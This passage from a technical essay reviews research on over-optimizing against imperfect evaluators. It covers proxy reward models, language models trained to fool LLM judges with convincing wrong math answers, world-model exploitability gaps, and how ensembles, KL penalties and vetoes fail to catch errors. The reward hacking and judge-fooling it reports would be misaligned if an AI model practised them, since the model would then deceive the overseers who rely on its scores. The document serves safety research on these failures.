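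The decline is evidence that the proxies' errors were not independent normal noise. With such noise, the gold score would have lagged behind the proxy score but kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn to reward longer answers, for example, and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

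### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much the amount of training data matters, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and searches over up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Each proxy's highest gold score across all search sizes grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons it was trained on.

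If the curve continued, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve based on ln M fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but peak quality clearly grows more slowly than the square root of M.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from a simple model in which the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

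improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, the limit stops rising because the data can't support further improvement. The divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n, so ten times as much data justifies at most about ten times as many candidates. The earlier calculation with independent normal errors allowed 100,000 times as many because it assumed that more data makes the evaluator more accurate about every candidate, whereas in this model comparisons provide no information about answers outside the data.

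There may also be no initial improvement. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school math problems and rewarded them when a judge that did not see the right answer found their solution correct. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 150 training steps. The last column, measured on training problems, compares the start with steps 101 to 150.

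| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |
| The correct answer | – | 61% → 65% | – |

The model improved when the reward depended on the correct answer, so it could learn from this kind of training. When the judges set the reward, it mainly learned to write convincing mistakes. The largest judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

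The last column matters most for a veto because it shows how often a judge fails to reject wrong answers. For the best judge in the table, this miss rate more than doubled during training, from the 22 percent a developer would have measured beforehand. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, more accurate judges generally ended up being fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. However, both the models and the judges were small.

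Greater accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always make an evaluator better to optimize against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that a judge preferred. They compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave one directly. The reasoning judges agreed with a larger gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the gold judge rated the writers trained with direct judges higher in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a better writer when its accuracy was 79.2 percent than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

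This reversal may partly reflect the gold judge's bias, because it also gives its verdicts directly. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it chose the stories from the direct judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. A high gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing. When one writer's gold rating was at its highest, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line.

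Later work supports the central finding of 2022 that optimizing against an imperfect evaluator widens the gap between score and true quality, though usually by less when the evaluator is larger. The effect of more search on true quality varies. Quality doesn't decline when errors are independent and normal, and it barely rose with Wang's judges, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in describing a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and related methods. Developers have to measure the safe amount of search for their own evaluator, because they can't infer it from a published curve or an accuracy score.

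### The exploitability gap

For a world model, Yu and colleagues propose to measure over-optimization directly. An optimizer uses the model to find a policy π̂, and a test in the real environment then shows how much the model overrated it:

exploitability gap = predicted return of π̂ − actual return of π̂

This overestimate is the optimizer's curse applied to a policy instead of a single option. For Ariq and Ahmad's worst cheetah policy, the gap grew from about 43 points to 223 during training.

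Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty studies of world models for evaluating, planning or training robot behavior and found essentially none that reported this number, although a few gave related figures. They checked the main metrics in each study but not every appendix. Many of the studies report only how realistic the model's predictions look and how well the final policy performs. The policy's performance doesn't show how much the world model contributed, because it also depends on the reward model, the optimizer and the training data.

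Testing how well a model ranks a fixed set of policies can't replace testing it under search either, because an optimizer can find situations that none of those policies reach. Yu and colleagues recommend searching for the model's highest-rated action sequences, carrying out the safe ones, and reporting both the gap and the failure rate. For real robots, where trials are expensive, they suggest at least checking whether the highest-rated plans succeed.

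A search can help even when the gap is large. In the earlier example with normal errors, half of the winner's score was error, but the choice was still much better than a random one. Developers should also report the *lift*, which is how much better the optimized policy is than the one they started with. The gap also includes any mistakes in scoring, so measuring the predictor alone requires an exact scorer.

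### A planning test

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a small scale in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. Their world models are computer programs that a language model produces from written rules. The system accepts a program only if it runs properly and never breaks certain stated conditions, such as a quantity staying above zero.

The test simulates a software project. At each of 12 steps, a planner chooses among actions such as shipping features, fixing bugs and cleaning up old code. The final score is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the "technical debt" from hasty work. The planner applies this formula to the situations its world model predicts, so the scoring is exact and only the world model can be wrong.

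| How the planner chooses | Steps it looks ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With the verified program | 3 | 7.5 |
| With the true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| By a simple rule, without a model | 0 | 5.0 |
| At random | 0 | 3.8 |
| With a language model that predicts the next situation | 2 | 0.0 |

A bad predictor was therefore worse than none, because the planner relied on its predictions and chose worse actions than it would have at random. Schwoebel and colleagues note that when the program could not read the language model's reply, it assumed that the action changed nothing, so the score of 0.0 mixes wrong predictions with unreadable ones. They argue that in either case, planning with an unverified model is worse than not planning. That is true of this setup, but if most of the replies were unreadable, the result is little evidence of how well language models predict. The language model also had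 only 7 billion parameters and was run fewer steps ahead because it was slow.

The verified program had exact written rules to work from, which few real predictors have. The checks can't show that those rules are right, and they become less useful as worlds grow more complicated. Programs for worlds with four interacting rules answered every test question correctly, but accuracy fell to 53 percent with eight rules and 15 percent with sixteen.

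In a further comparison, Schwoebel and colleagues trained predictors on 10,000 recorded steps instead of giving them the rules. Two of these had similar accuracy but very different results:

| Predictor | Correct on ordinary cases | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program | 100% | 7.5 |
| Memory of the most similar recorded case | 100% | 5.7 |
| Koopman model (a linear model of transformed variables) | 75% | 5.6 |
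| Neural network | 70% | −2.6 |

A 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy accompanied a difference of more than 8 points in the planning score. The memory-based predictor made no mistakes on ordinary cases, but the planner still scored lower with it than with the verified program. When the quantities in the simulation were ten times larger than usual, the trained predictors got every case wrong. An optimizer can easily produce plans that lead to such unfamiliar situations.

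### Ways to limit the search

A developer who can't make an evaluator accurate enough can limit how hard a system searches against it, most simply by having the system consider fewer candidates. This can lose surprisingly little of the improvement. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 100 candidates achieves 94 percent of the peak improvement, and the best of 10 achieves 72 percent. The maximum risk of choosing a catastrophic action that the evaluator missed is roughly proportional to the number of candidates. Cutting a search from 1,400 candidates to 100 would therefore reduce that maximum by a factor of about 14 while losing 6 percent of the improvement.

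Predictors gave a similar result in the block-pushing task that Lu and colleagues used, where tripling the number of candidates did not raise the success rate. But a smaller search may not find any good candidates when they are rare.

Another way is to penalize a system for moving away from its original behavior, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

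A strong penalty can limit how much the writer improves. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the highest gold rating was about 378 under the strongest penalty and at least 1,122 under the weakest (higher is better). The weakest penalty let the writer move much further from its original behavior, which over this range raised the gold judge's ratings of its stories. The runs were too short to show whether the ratings would have fallen later under the weakest penalty.

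A limit on KL divergence also protects poorly against rare disasters, because it restricts only an average. Suppose the original system takes a certain catastrophic action once in a million times. A divergence of 1 allows only modest changes in common behavior, but it lets that action's probability rise to about 9.5 percent. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise it to at most 1 in 10,000, even though its divergence can be as high as 4.6.

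A developer can also use several evaluators and count only the lowest score. A bad action then gets a high score only if every evaluator overrates it. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that this nearly eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n with reward models. But the method favors actions that are easy to judge. If five evaluators give scores from 3 to 20 to a plan that is worth 12, and all give 5 to a plan that is worth 5, the developer chooses the worse plan and loses 7 points. Running five evaluators also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

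The protection depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the related method of averaging the scores. If J evaluators each have errors with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten evaluators reduces the typical error by only 26 percent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 29 percent. Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. Evaluators that all overlook the same problem will agree with one another, so the developer needs an outside check, such as real results.

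The same applies when any one of several evaluators can veto an action. If five evaluators each miss 10 percent of catastrophic actions, and their misses are independent, 1 catastrophic action in 100,000 gets past all five. If all five miss the same actions, 1 in 10 gets past. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 1 percent of harmless actions, the group can wrongly reject up to 5 percent of them.

The remaining way is to shorten the horizon, so that the planner relies on fewer uncertain predictions. In the gridworld experiment, small errors were harmless when the planner looked one step ahead but harmful when it looked four steps ahead. The right horizon differs greatly between environments, however. Schwoebel and colleagues had their language model predict 20 steps in three simulated worlds. On average, its first mistake came between the first and second steps in a software project, at the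 second step in a hospital-style triage queue, and at the eleventh in an orchard.

The scores from the software project give a rough idea of how much is lost by shortening the planning horizon. The simple rule that didn't look ahead scored 5.0, a third less than planning with an exact model. The two methods differ in more than their horizon, so the loss from shortening it alone could be smaller. For a veto, the loss may be much larger, because a planner that looks two steps ahead can't reject an action for a harm that comes at step ten.

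Predicting the end of a sequence directly, instead of step by step, is only sometimes more accurate. In another test, Schwoebel and colleagues trained one language model to predict single steps and another to predict only the final situation. For sequences as long as those in training, the step-by-step model was right 70 percent of the time and the direct model 58 percent. For longer sequences, the step-by-step model was right 68 percent of the time and the direct model 75 percent, because the step-by-step model's mistakes accumulated.

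### Predictors and catastrophes

The evidence is much stronger for scorers than for predictors. Gao, Aouad, Raychev and their colleagues all measured scorers over large ranges of search or training, and Wang did so with answers that are objectively right or wrong. The evidence on predictors comes from a few robot simulations and one simulated software project. They show that optimization can exploit a predictor's mistakes even when the scorer is perfect, but not how the loss grows with the number of candidates, so nobody can yet draw the equivalent of the 2022 curves for a consequence predictor.

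None of these experiments includes catastrophic outcomes. The worst outcomes are a dull story, a wrong sum, a failed robot task or a simulated project full of bugs. A result such as "100 candidates achieve 94 percent of the peak" describes average quality, and a system with an excellent average could still occasionally choose something disastrous.

The exploitability gap has the same weakness when developers estimate it from a limited number of trials. Suppose an optimized policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of a catastrophe worth −100,000 points, and the world model predicts no such risk. This risk adds 10 points to the true gap. But 1,000 test runs would have about a 90 percent chance of including no catastrophe, and the measured gap would then leave out those 10 points. Outside a simulator, Yu and colleagues' procedure carries out only safe actions, so developers can't use it to test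 the unsafe ones, which matter most.

Of the experiments here, Wang's math problems come closest to testing a veto under optimization. Wrong answers were common and harmless, so Wang could count how many got past the judge as training went on. A similar test of a predictor would use a simulated world with known catastrophes, made common enough to count, and measure the miss rate on the actions that the search selects, to see whether it rises as it did for Wang's judges.
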